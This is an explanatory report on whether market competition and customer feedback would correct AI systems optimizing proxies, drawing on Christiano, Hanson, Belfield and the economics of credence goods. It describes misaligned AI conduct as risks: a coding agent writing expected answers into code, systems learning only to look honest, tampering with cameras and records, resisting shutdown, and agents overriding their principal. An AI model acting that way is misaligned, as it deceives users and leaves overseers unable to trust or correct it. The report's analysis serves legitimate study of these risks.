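# Would market competition and consumer feedback correct AI that optimizes the wrong measures?

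## What does it mean to say that markets would correct a badly aimed AI?

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm's conduct from rivals and from customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere. Some researchers fear that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that aim at the wrong thing. A common objection is that market discipline would largely correct this, because a company selling such a system would lose its customers and then its funding. Whether this is right depends on what "the wrong thing" is and who can notice it.

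### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. The philosopher Sven Neth gives both examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and grants that proxies are often useful, since what people really care about may be too complicated to measure. Problems start when someone tries hard to raise the number. A school can raise its scores by drilling students on old exam papers, and a walker with a bad knee can harm their health by reaching the day's step count.

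Developers optimize AI systems heavily for numerical measures, commonly by scoring what a system does and adjusting it toward higher scores. The score is usually a proxy for the real goal, as when a user's thumbs-up stands in for a useful answer. A proxy-optimizing AI pursues the proxy even where it departs from the goal. Such a system is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those of the people it should serve.

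An example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the damage can come late. A platform ranks videos or posts for its users. Overall value is the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they see, and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder, and well-being is harder still, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and quality.

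In a made-up example, the ranking starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the only things in its score, it reaches a point where all four are at 5 and the total is 20. Anyone judging the system then would call it a success. But it keeps shifting resources because its score is only 10 and can go higher. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the system's score has risen the whole way.

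This need not happen with every proxy. Neth argues that it happens when the proxy omits something that people now have and that matters so much that losing all of it would leave them worse off than today, whatever they gained elsewhere. He finds that condition plausible for most complex values. His result applies to the long run, without specifying when this would happen.

### Christiano's scenario

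In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) extended this worry from single products to a whole society. He starts from the premise that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can run experiments to find out which messages win a man's vote. It is harder to help him work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning, which improves software by searching through huge numbers of strategies, makes the first kind of task much easier and helps less with the second.

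Christiano wrote that people will try to direct AI's power using proxies, and that over time the proxies will stop matching what they stand for. In his account, companies will deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit", and eventually this will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces will drive down complaints, in the end by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors who want to use their profits to affect the world will have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so.

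In Christiano's scenario, for a while people recognize the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Then the repairs become too complex for human reasoning, and people hand them to automated systems that themselves pursue some easily measured objective. People may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time. Christiano feared that humans would lose the ability to influence where their society goes.

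The second half of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well until they no longer need to. Early on, such a system would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless, so customers would have no reason to complain. The argument about markets applies mainly to the first half, where the systems pursue the measures that people gave them.

### The objection and its six conditions

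The objection rests on the fact that a company cannot set its own profit, because the money comes from people who choose to pay. An AI that serves people badly loses customers, then revenue, then capital, and better rivals replace it, without anyone having to be kind. On this view, if an AI manipulates its customers, a rival can win them over by selling the same service without the manipulation. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a baker who earns more by making tastier or cheaper bread, and so serves the community as if guided by an "invisible hand". Economists have a theorem that states the conditions under which such a result holds exactly.

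The objection also has some mathematical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that their system could, at least in theory, go on producing value if the human kept changing the proxy in response to what the system had done. Someone who trusts markets can say that customers force this revision, because a company that loses subscriptions has a reason to ask what its measure leaves out. But Neth points out that the result depends on people being able to measure each thing that matters at the time it matters, and they adopted proxies because they could not.

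Markets can correct a firm even if some customers aren't watchful. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving a firm ("exit") from complaining to it ("voice"). According to the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute's (2023) summary of his argument, a firm needs both alert and inert customers to recover. The alert ones signal the defect by leaving, and the inert ones stay and give the firm time to fix it. A firm that loses all its customers at once has no chance to recover, although a better firm may take its place.

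For this process to remove a proxy failure, six conditions must hold together:

1. The harm falls on the customer.
2. The customer notices the harm and traces it to the product.
3. A better alternative is on sale.
4. Leaving is worth its cost.
5. The lost custom or capital reaches those who decide how the system works.
6. The firm removes the fault, and not only its signs, before the damage is past repair. If the firm goes under instead, whoever takes over its customers must be free of the fault.

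Each can hold in part, and then correction is slower or weaker.

Harm often falls on someone other than the customer. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside the transaction, so the price does not include it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a bakery whose noise disturbs its neighbors. The bread is good and the customers keep coming. They might all prefer a town of quiet bakeries, but their individual purchases often do not reflect that preference.

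Buyers have difficulty noticing the harm when the seller knows more about quality than they do, which is called information asymmetry. A company can study its system's errors across millions of conversations, while each user sees only their own. With AI, the company may not know about a defect either, in which case even an honest company can't disclose it and buyers who suspect a problem can't find out by asking.

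An alternative supplier helps only if its AI aims at something better. If all the suppliers train their systems toward the same score, a customer who switches gets the same fault. Switching also has costs. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had generally treated exit as costless, except where loyalty holds people back, and complaint as costly. That assumption fits a shopper choosing between bakeries better than a firm that has spent years building its accounts and procedures around one AI supplier.

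### A budgeting assistant and a flattering adviser

Suppose a subscription app reads a household's bank statements and reports how much money remains each month. Its developers adjusted it to get high user ratings, and users rated summaries higher when they showed more money left. The app has begun to count some refunds twice, so it reports $300 when the account holds $100.

This is a true proxy failure, and a market could correct it. The person harmed is the subscriber, whose card is declined. The bank balance contradicts the app, so there is little doubt about the cause. The subscriber can switch to another budgeting app or a spreadsheet, and moving the records takes an afternoon. Cancellations and angry reviews reach the managers, whose income depends on renewals. Their engineers can check the totals by simple addition, then find and remove the double counting. The household has lost some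 money and patience, but it can recover both.

Suppose people consult an AI adviser about politics, health and the state of the world. Its developers trained it to raise the share of users who say they feel well informed. In one of his pairs, Christiano contrasts reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty, which is easy to measure, with increasing their knowledge of the world, which is hard to measure. The adviser gives confident, tidy answers and leaves out whatever would unsettle users.

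The harm falls partly on the user and partly on people affected by the user's votes and recommendations. The user has no clear measure, such as a bank balance, to check the answers against, and the product removes the discomfort that might have prompted a second opinion. Even a user who senses that their decisions are turning out badly faces two difficulties that Neth describes for proxies in general: the effects may arrive long after the cause, and other events may explain them just as well. Although canceling is easy, hardly anyone wants to, and a more candid adviser, if one is on sale, would feel worse during a week's trial.

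In this case, market pressure favors the badly aimed product. The feedback managers get from customers consists of renewals. Investors see growth and supply more capital. Rivals who want the same growth have a reason to copy the product.

If a scandal did force the company to act, the company could train the adviser to sound more careful without making it more accurate. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) describes something similar in policing. American police departments used a system called CompStat to track crime, and its figures affected officers' pay and promotion. Clarke reports that in one year recorded crime in New York was down by 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

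The adviser is an invented case and a hard one for the objection. Some of its work would eventually be tested. If it recommended bad investments, for instance, the user's account would show the losses. Markets should correct those parts of its work more effectively than its descriptions of world affairs.

### Faulty products and lost control

Both cases concern a single product that fails its user. In Christiano's scenario, by contrast, control gradually passes from people to AI systems, and this can happen while the products do what their buyers want. Suppose a firm replaces its purchasing staff with an AI system that is faster and finds lower prices. Its competitors follow, training programs for purchasing staff close, and after some years nobody in the industry can do the work or judge whether the system does it well. At no point did any firm have reason to complain about the product.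 The harm comes from the combined effect of all the purchases, which no single buyer takes into account.

Clarke asked why people would not reverse course once they saw where this led, and gave five reasons. First, any company or government that holds back alone loses ground in the short term. Second, people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Third, it is unclear whether the situation is bad, because the systems improve every quantity that anyone measures. Fourth, society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Fifth, the systems may resist being switched off, since that would lower their scores. In the first reason, competition is itself the obstacle, because the same competition that should hurt a bad budgeting app also hurts a firm that declines to automate.

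Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They later sold land to the British for goods such as guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because war devastated the tribes that had no guns. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and by 1872 the British had a large say in its future. The Māori lost land and influence even though the guns they bought worked. But the British also broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive as evidence about AI.

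The two kinds of failure differ in how much delay matters. A household that waits a month to cancel a budgeting app loses little. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, the system could stop them, and eventually they can no longer roll back the changes. How bad that would be is unsettled. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than the present one, in which people corrected the proxies along the way and the proxies came to capture much of what they value.

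A good record of correcting ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence about this larger failure, and may even hide it. Writing about influence-seeking systems in the second half of his essay, Christiano remarked that a society that is good at stopping small failures may get no medium-sized warnings before a large one. Markets that quickly repaired every budgeting app would be one way for a society to stop small failures.

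## Who argues that competition would discipline AI firms, and how have critics replied?

Economists and AI researchers have argued about market discipline mostly in essays and blog comments. Those who expect it to work say that hired agents rarely ruin the people they work for, that unsafe products don't sell, and that a company bears the consequences of its own systems' mistakes. Critics dispute each claim, and some add that competition can't help if nobody knows how to build a better product.

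### Hanson's argument from hired agents

In a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano's fear conflicted with decades of research on what happens when one person hires another.

When a person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for them, the agent usually knows things the principal doesn't and does things the principal can't see. For example, a mechanic may replace a part that had years left in it. An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond normal pay from this hidden knowledge or action. The principal can also lose without the agent gaining anything, as when a driver who distrusts the mechanic turns down a repair the car needs.

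Hanson expected such losses to grow roughly in step with the work. As an invented example, suppose a principal now gets $90 of the $100 that a perfect agent would deliver. If AI multiplies the work by ten, then on Hanson's view the principal should get about $900 of $1,000. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would instead grow so fast that the principal ended up with less than the original $90, perhaps nothing.

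Hanson knew of no research showing that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when principals can't see what they do, when luck strongly affects results, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the rents in those models tend to be modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with abler ministers, and he suspected the opposite. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to make the case.

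A comment on Hanson's post gives the abstract of an early test, Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023). In a simple online shopping task, AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. The result shows that conflicts between principal and agent can arise with AI too, but it doesn't show how large the losses would be in ordinary business, and both models are now old.

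Christiano has said that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and use them to gain influence, until people were richer than before but had little say over the future. Suppose AI systems receive 5 percent of all income and reinvest all of it, while people receive the other 95 percent and save 1 percent of their share. The systems would then add more than five times as much to their capital each year as people would, and employers would have little reason to complain about the systems' work.

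So Hanson and Christiano were partly talking about different things. Hanson's reading was natural, since Christiano had written of companies turning to extortion and theft. Hanson also accepted that AIs might save and eventually control most capital, depending on how property works, but he treated this as a separate and familiar worry. The size of the rents is a question of fact, but economic models of hiring don't measure how bad it would be for people to grow rich while losing influence. History gives the optimists some support here. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has mostly improved.

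Hanson's evidence is also limited. Economists have built very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, because they usually study firms that hire workers or managers. Their models also tend to assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce their agreements. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. Modest rents in these models are therefore weak evidence about an AI that can do things its owner hasn't thought of.

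Hanson has replied that people can make this complaint about any theory, since every theory simplifies. He argues that real employers often face surprises, so if models without surprises explained real employment badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. Hanson can fairly ask critics for a model of their own, but if neither side has a model that fits the case, his point about who must make the argument doesn't help predict what will happen.

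The example of the young monarch is also of limited comfort, because the child's safety depends largely on other adults who are as able as the ministers and can watch them. Guards have killed the kings they were supposed to protect, and rival ministers help only as long as they don't join forces. Competition among AIs could be fiercer than among human ministers, because copying a system is cheap and a large supply of agents should push rents down. But copies of one system might also coordinate easily, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make agents harder to manage. Nobody knows yet which effect would be larger.

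### The argument that safety sells

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023) that safety gives AI companies a competitive advantage. His main example was OpenAI, which said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had grown to more than 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it.

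Belfield pointed out that a company can't make money from a model it has had to take down. In 2016, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because it had made racist remarks. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made up academic papers and presented them as real, three days after releasing it.

Embarrassing faults can end a product quickly, but the faults in these cases were easy to detect. Anyone could see what was wrong with Tay, and a reader can check whether an academic paper exists. Belfield describes a less encouraging case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist and then threatened them. Microsoft limited the number of messages in an exchange, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. Belfield wrote that it was unclear why the model had behaved so strangely. A customer who sees only that the strange messages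 have stopped can't tell whether the company repaired the system or covered up the fault.

The commercial argument is stronger for AI agents that do office work by operating other software. A business buys them to get work done, so it cares much more about reliability than charm. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program until it passes a set of tests, and the agent writes the expected answers into the code. The program passes every test but fails with its first real customer. A buyer will stop paying after this happens a few times, and a developer who can prevent it has something valuable to sell.

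Critics accept most of this but reply that sales depend on whether a system *appears* to do what its users want. In the coding example, that appearance lasts a few days, but it could last for years if the agent were writing risk reports for a pension fund. Work on faults that customers never notice also competes for money with work that makes the product faster, cheaper or more capable, so companies have the least reason to pay for it. Defenders answer that companies have already made the easy gains in speed and cost, and that a dollar spent on alignment may now buy more improvement.

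The case for market discipline depends largely on whether the methods that stop visible faults also stop hidden ones. If they do, customers who pay for protection from visible faults will also get protection from hidden ones. OpenAI is fairly hopeful about learning from faults as they appear. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so the company releases systems step by step and studies how people use and misuse them. This works to the extent that future faults resemble current ones. It doesn't depend on competition, since a monopoly could learn from its users in the same way.

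Some people who make the commercial argument rely on public alarm as much as on customers. They expect governments, journalists, employees and boards to stop a company from selling its most powerful system if it can't show that the system is safe. In early 2020 the United States went from near-indifference about covid to lockdowns within weeks, and the public could react to dangerous AI just as abruptly. A convincing solution to alignment would then be worth a fortune, even if there were only a 50 percent chance that the public would demand one.

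This argument may turn out to be right, but making it means conceding a good deal to the critics, because the pressure would come largely from people who had never bought the product, through powers that customers don't have. Some of those who made the argument in 2023 also said that companies were not on course to solve the problem, so if the reward was already so large, it hadn't yet had the expected effect.

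### Dishonest employee or carbon emissions

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more hopeful picture of what customers can check. They expect most of AI's value to come from systems with short-term goals, whose products people can judge on their merits, such as software or a bridge design. Nobody can confidently assess a company's long-term strategy until the company has tried it. They think AI will have less of an advantage there, since events years ahead are hard for anyone to predict. If they are right, buyers will be able to check much of the work they pay for, and faults like the budgeting app's will be more common than faults like the flattering adviser's.

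In the comments on *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*, one reader doubted that society would act on early warnings about AI. The reader compared the situation to climate change, which many people and major polluters kept denying after decades of measurements.

Another participant replied that the comparison fails because the harm from burning fossil fuels falls almost entirely on people other than the polluter. The participant argued that a company using a misaligned AI is more like one that employs a dishonest person, keeps sloppy accounts or takes secret shortcuts in its engineering. All of these can hurt the company badly, so companies take expensive precautions against them. The participant was quite unsure how far this held, and agreed that the climate comparison would be convincing if outsiders bore nearly all the harm from misaligned AI.

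The first reader answered with a story in which AI systems start to commit something like accounting fraud and companies find they can train the behavior away. Reported fraud falls, and regulators require everyone to use the same training. But some of the systems have only learned to look honest, and few people want to hear this because the fraud figures are good. Companies hand over more and more of the economy until the systems control enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Each business does what is sensible for itself at every point. The reader compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each course of treatment may help the patient while resistant bacteria spread to others.

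Both comparisons can be true of the same system at different times. When a single dishonest bookkeeper empties an account, the employer loses money. But if copies of that bookkeeper handle the accounts of half the companies in a country, most of the people harmed by a coordinated theft would not have hired the bookkeeper.

The participants disagreed about whether training would make AI systems honest or just better at hiding. They also had different sizes of harm in mind. A company's owners can lose roughly what the company is worth. That loss would cover much of the damage from fraud or a badly built bridge, so the employee comparison works well for harms of that size. It would cover almost none of the damage if people lost control of the economy, which makes that harm much more like emissions.

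### When there is no better product to buy

The argument for competition assumes that a company can replace a dishonest AI system with an honest one. Christiano questioned that assumption in a 2021 story in which companies and governments use AI systems that look for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight. Early on, one system runs a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and an automated factory fabricates its earnings reports. Customers find out after some months and are angry.

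People then switch to systems that avoid human disapproval over longer periods, roughly as those who make the market objection expect. Frauds that would come out within months become rare, and the remaining systems are those whose deceptions go undetected for longer. Some eventually tamper with cameras and records so that everything appears to be going well. Customer feedback has made the problem harder to see, even though it has worked throughout.

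Christiano explains that people keep using such systems because they are often useful despite being misaligned, and nobody in the story knows how to build an aligned one that is about as useful. Competition can't favor an equally useful aligned system if no firm can offer one. Suppose a misaligned system saves a customer $100 but costs them $20 through its faults, while an aligned rival saves them $60 and has no faults. The customer keeps $80 with the first and $60 with the second. Even someone who knew all of this would buy the misaligned system, and for that one purchase they would be right.

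Aligned systems might plausibly be less useful. A business that wants an AI to write good code can have people judge whether each step makes sense, or it can run the code and reward whatever works. The second method gives the system more reason to tamper with the results, but the first may hold it back, because people won't recognize every good idea before they see it succeed. A comment on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* describes this possible handicap and adds that its size is unclear. Careful buyers might accept a small handicap, but a company that accepts a large one will lose business to one that doesn't.

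People who trust markets have a good reply to this. In the example above, an inventor who removed the faults without reducing the savings could charge customers up to $20 more. Competition therefore gives companies a financial reason to research better products, and the largest technology companies, which badly want their systems to follow instructions, can afford a lot of that research.

Christiano doubts this will be enough. He has argued that for many uses, people will be reasonably happy with a system that seems to do a good job, keeps the board content and passes the best audits humans can follow. Those customers don't know they are losing $20, so they won't pay anyone to get it back. He also thinks a research field is hard to expand quickly, and that if AI advances fast, researchers who start late may not finish in time.

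Whether anyone can build an equally useful aligned system is an engineering question, and a single discovery could change the answer. Until then, losing $20 out of every $100 is a tolerable price for useful software, unless the same systems are also taking over the accounts, sensors and audits that buyers would need to recognize a better product.

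## When does economic theory expect markets to correct themselves?

The first welfare theorem is a precise version of Adam Smith's invisible hand. It applies when there is a market for everything people care about, no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, nobody's purchases affect outsiders, and everyone knows the quality of what they buy. Under these conditions, once supply equals demand in every market, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

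To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new goods must cost more than she can afford at current prices, since otherwise she would have bought them already. For the same reason, everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as what they have now. The new goods are therefore worth more in total than the present ones. But firms seeking profit already produce whatever is worth most at current prices, so they can't produce that larger total. The proof fails if Ana's better option isn't on sale or she doesn't know how good it is, because then the fact that she hasn't bought it doesn't show that she couldn't afford it.

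Pareto efficiency is also a modest standard. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it, because helping the others would make the owner worse off. The economist Jean Tirole makes this point in his lecture slides *Ethics and Markets* (2022), writing that the distribution that markets generate "has no reason to fit society's moral standards". The future Christiano fears, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, could also be Pareto efficient.

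### How far markets for AI services meet the conditions

**Complete markets.** The theorem requires a price for every good at every future date and in every circumstance. A customer can buy a month of an AI service but can't buy insurance against people losing control of the economy, and people who aren't yet born can't buy anything. No real economy fully meets this condition, and for AI, markets are least complete for slow harms to a whole society.

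**Price-taking.** The theorem assumes that sellers accept the market price, as a wheat farmer does, but the few companies that build the most capable AI models set their own. This difference probably matters less for this report's question, because market power mainly raises prices and doesn't by itself lead companies to optimize a product for the wrong measure.

The budgeting app roughly meets the condition of **no externalities**. The flattering adviser doesn't, because its answers influence votes, which affect other people. Making companies liable for such harm is a separate problem from satisfying customers.

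**Known quality.** Buyers can know the quality of an AI service for some work, such as adding up a bank balance, but hardly at all for other work, such as describing world affairs. The objection depends most on this condition.

Economists also take people's preferences as given when they prove the theorem. Suppose a woman who would rather spend her evenings with friends tries a companion chatbot, and after six months she prefers the chatbot. She is worse off by her old preferences but not by her new ones. The market gives her what she now wants, but the theorem provides no way to decide which preferences should count. The theorem therefore doesn't cover products that change what people want. Advertising raised this problem long before AI did, but a chatbot that adapts to each user may be able to change preferences more.

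### When stronger competition improves conduct

Even if some competition improves firms' conduct, more competition doesn't necessarily improve it further. Tirole and the economist Mathias Dewatripont studied this in a model where each firm chooses a price and how ethically to behave. Behaving badly can attract customers, as when a doctor gains patients by prescribing opioids freely.

In the model, stronger competition makes customers switch more readily, so a firm that cuts corners wins more of them. It also lowers prices, so each customer brings in less profit. Tirole reports that when prices can move freely, these two effects cancel exactly, and firms behave the same way whether they compete fiercely or form a cartel. When prices are fixed, each customer remains just as profitable, so stronger competition makes conduct worse. If customers prefer ethical firms, however, stronger competition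 under fixed prices improves conduct.

The flattering adviser resembles the bad case if its basic version is free. The company can't compete by lowering the price, and flattery attracts users, so a new rival would give it more reason to flatter. A business buying a coding agent is closer to the good case, provided the business can tell when a supplier cuts corners.

### Search, experience and credence goods

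Economists usually classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. The buyer can't fully judge a credence good even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) attributes the distinction between search and experience goods to Phillip Nelson (1970) and the addition of credence goods to Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973).

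Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. In the first, the buyer can see whether a problem is solved but not whether the solution was the right one. A driver knows that the car now starts, but not whether it needed a new engine part. In the second, the buyer never learns what they received, as with tuna that the seller says was caught without harming dolphins.

One AI service can belong to all of these classes. A user can check its speed in a free trial and learn within days whether its code runs, but may never learn whether its account of a political dispute left out something important. The budgeting app was an experience good because the user could soon see the error in the bank balance, while much of what the flattering adviser does is closer to a credence good, like the tuna.

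### How hidden quality can destroy a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives a classic example of what can happen when only sellers know the quality of their goods. The goods are used cars, and "lemons" are the bad ones. In a dollar version of the example, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so one that its owner values at $1,000 is worth $1,500 to a buyer. If everyone could see the quality, every car would be sold, with an average gain of $500 per car.

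Now suppose buyers can't tell the cars apart and the price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell, so the cars on sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers. Buyers who understand this won't pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average value to buyers drops to about $560. At any price *p*, the average car on sale is worth half of *p* to its owner and only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

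Something similar could happen to careful AI companies. Suppose customers can't tell accurate advisers from flattering ones and will pay only for average quality. A company that spends an extra $5 a month per user on accuracy can't charge more for it, so it loses money or stops. Akerlof explains that the reward for good quality in such a market goes mainly to sellers as a group, because buyers judge every seller by the average, and one seller's effort raises that average only slightly.

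But the AI market could also fail while sales remain high. In Akerlof's model, the market collapses only if sellers know more than buyers and buyers realize it. If neither side knows the quality of a particular car, he notes, cars still sell at a price that reflects expected quality. Similarly, an AI company that hasn't found a fault in its system can sell the system for years. Customers who overestimate the quality will also keep buying. Strong sales are therefore poor evidence that customers know what they are getting.

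Akerlof described several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk of bad quality to the seller, and licensing keeps out some unqualified sellers. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again. He noticed that American chain restaurants tended to appear on highways between cities, where customers are seldom local and can't know which independent restaurants are good.

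### Testing the remedies in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies on 936 students in a simulated market for repairs. The students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round a buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, both equally likely, and only the seller learned which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A successful treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and a failed one nothing. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

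The researchers varied four features, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a treatment that worked.
- Under *verifiability*, they had to charge for the treatment they had actually given.
- *Reputation* meant that buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before.
- *Competition* meant that buyers could compare four sellers' prices and choose among them.

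The table below gives some of the results. The third column is the share of serious problems that sellers treated too cheaply, and the fourth is the gains from trade as a share of the maximum.

| Features of the market | Buyers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Gains achieved | Buyer's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
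| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% | 1.21 |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% | 0.94 |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% | 2.59 |
| Liability | 82% | none possible | 84% | 2.12 |
| Liability and competition | 99% | none possible | 92% | 4.56 |

Standard theory predicted no trade when none of the four features was present. But almost half the buyers traded, and they earned less on average than if they had stayed out. More than a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although they would have earned more by cheating.

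Competition lowered the average price from about 7.1 points to 5.4 and drew in more buyers, but it didn't reliably improve treatment. Reputation reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of the occasions when it was possible, but it didn't reduce undertreatment. Buyers did react to bad treatment. In markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57 percent traded in the round after a successful treatment, compared with only 32 percent after being undertreated.

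Verifiability alone failed because of how sellers set their prices. They most often charged 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the thorough one, so they earned 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the thorough one. A seller could bill honestly and still earn more by undertreating. Sellers rarely set equal profit margins, although the theory had predicted that they would do so to show they had no reason to cheat.

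Market discipline worked best when competition, reputation and verifiability were combined. Undertreatment fell to 36 percent, and buyers did better than they would have by staying out of the market. Liability worked much better, but the researchers had implemented it by making undertreatment impossible. In real life someone has to prove that a service failed, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may find this difficult even in medicine. It would be harder still to prove that an AI adviser had left someone with a distorted picture of the world.

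Buyers in the experiment learned at the end of each round whether their treatment had worked, which made it easier than the case of the adviser. But they couldn't read reviews, and the market lasted only 16 rounds, which made it harder. In related experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, buyers always found out what quality they had received, and both reputation and competition had large effects. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation worked less well in their market because some cheating went undetected. This comparison supports relying on markets more for experience goods than for credence goods.

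### Reputation and the cost of delay

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, and later Carl Shapiro, explained how reputation can keep quality high without courts or inspectors. A trusted firm charges more than it costs to make a good product. If it secretly lowers quality, it saves money until customers find out, but then loses the extra profit on all future sales. The firm stays honest as long as those future profits are worth more than the savings.

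Reputation deters cheating only if prices are above cost. If competition removed all the profit from honest work, a firm would have nothing to lose by cheating. Reputation therefore cannot deter cheating in the perfectly competitive market that the first welfare theorem assumes.

A simple calculation shows how much delay matters. It is an illustration and not a model of any real company. Let an honest firm earn a profit of *h* in each period. Cheating adds *g* per period until customers discover it after *T* periods, and from then on profit is zero. The discount factor *d* is the present value of a dollar received one period from now. Honesty is worth *h* + *dh* + *d*²*h* and so on, which adds up to *h*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth (*h* + *g*)(1 − *d*^*T*)/(1 − *d*), because the income stops after *T* periods. Cheating therefore pays when

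*g*/*h* > *d*^*T* / (1 − *d*^*T*).

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and honest work earns $100 a period. If customers discover cheating after one period, cheating pays only if it adds more than $900 a period. If they take 10 periods, about $54 a period is enough, and if they take 30, a little over $4. For some products, discovery has taken decades.

The result also depends on what happens after the cheating is discovered. If enough customers stay for the firm to keep half its honest profit, each threshold falls by half, and cheating that takes 10 periods to discover becomes profitable at about $27. A fine or damages would raise the threshold.

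The calculation also applies to a company that doesn't know whether its AI has a fault, because the company can "cheat" by not looking. Suppose customers would notice a fault only after 30 periods, and finding and fixing it would cost $10 a period. Not looking saves more than the $4 threshold, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't look. If customers would notice the fault after one period, the same company would pay the $10.

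### Restaurant hygiene grades

If customers could see the fault before buying, a dishonest firm would have no period of extra profit. Los Angeles County gave customers similar information about restaurant hygiene. Inspectors had visited kitchens for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month the county passed a rule, and from January 1998 inspectors issued cards graded A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

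Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants' inspection scores and revenue before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by about 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100. Customers evidently cared about hygiene but had lacked the information to act on it.

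*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that even before hygiene grade cards were introduced, belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's reputation without doing their share to maintain it. Hygiene still improved significantly once the cards appeared.

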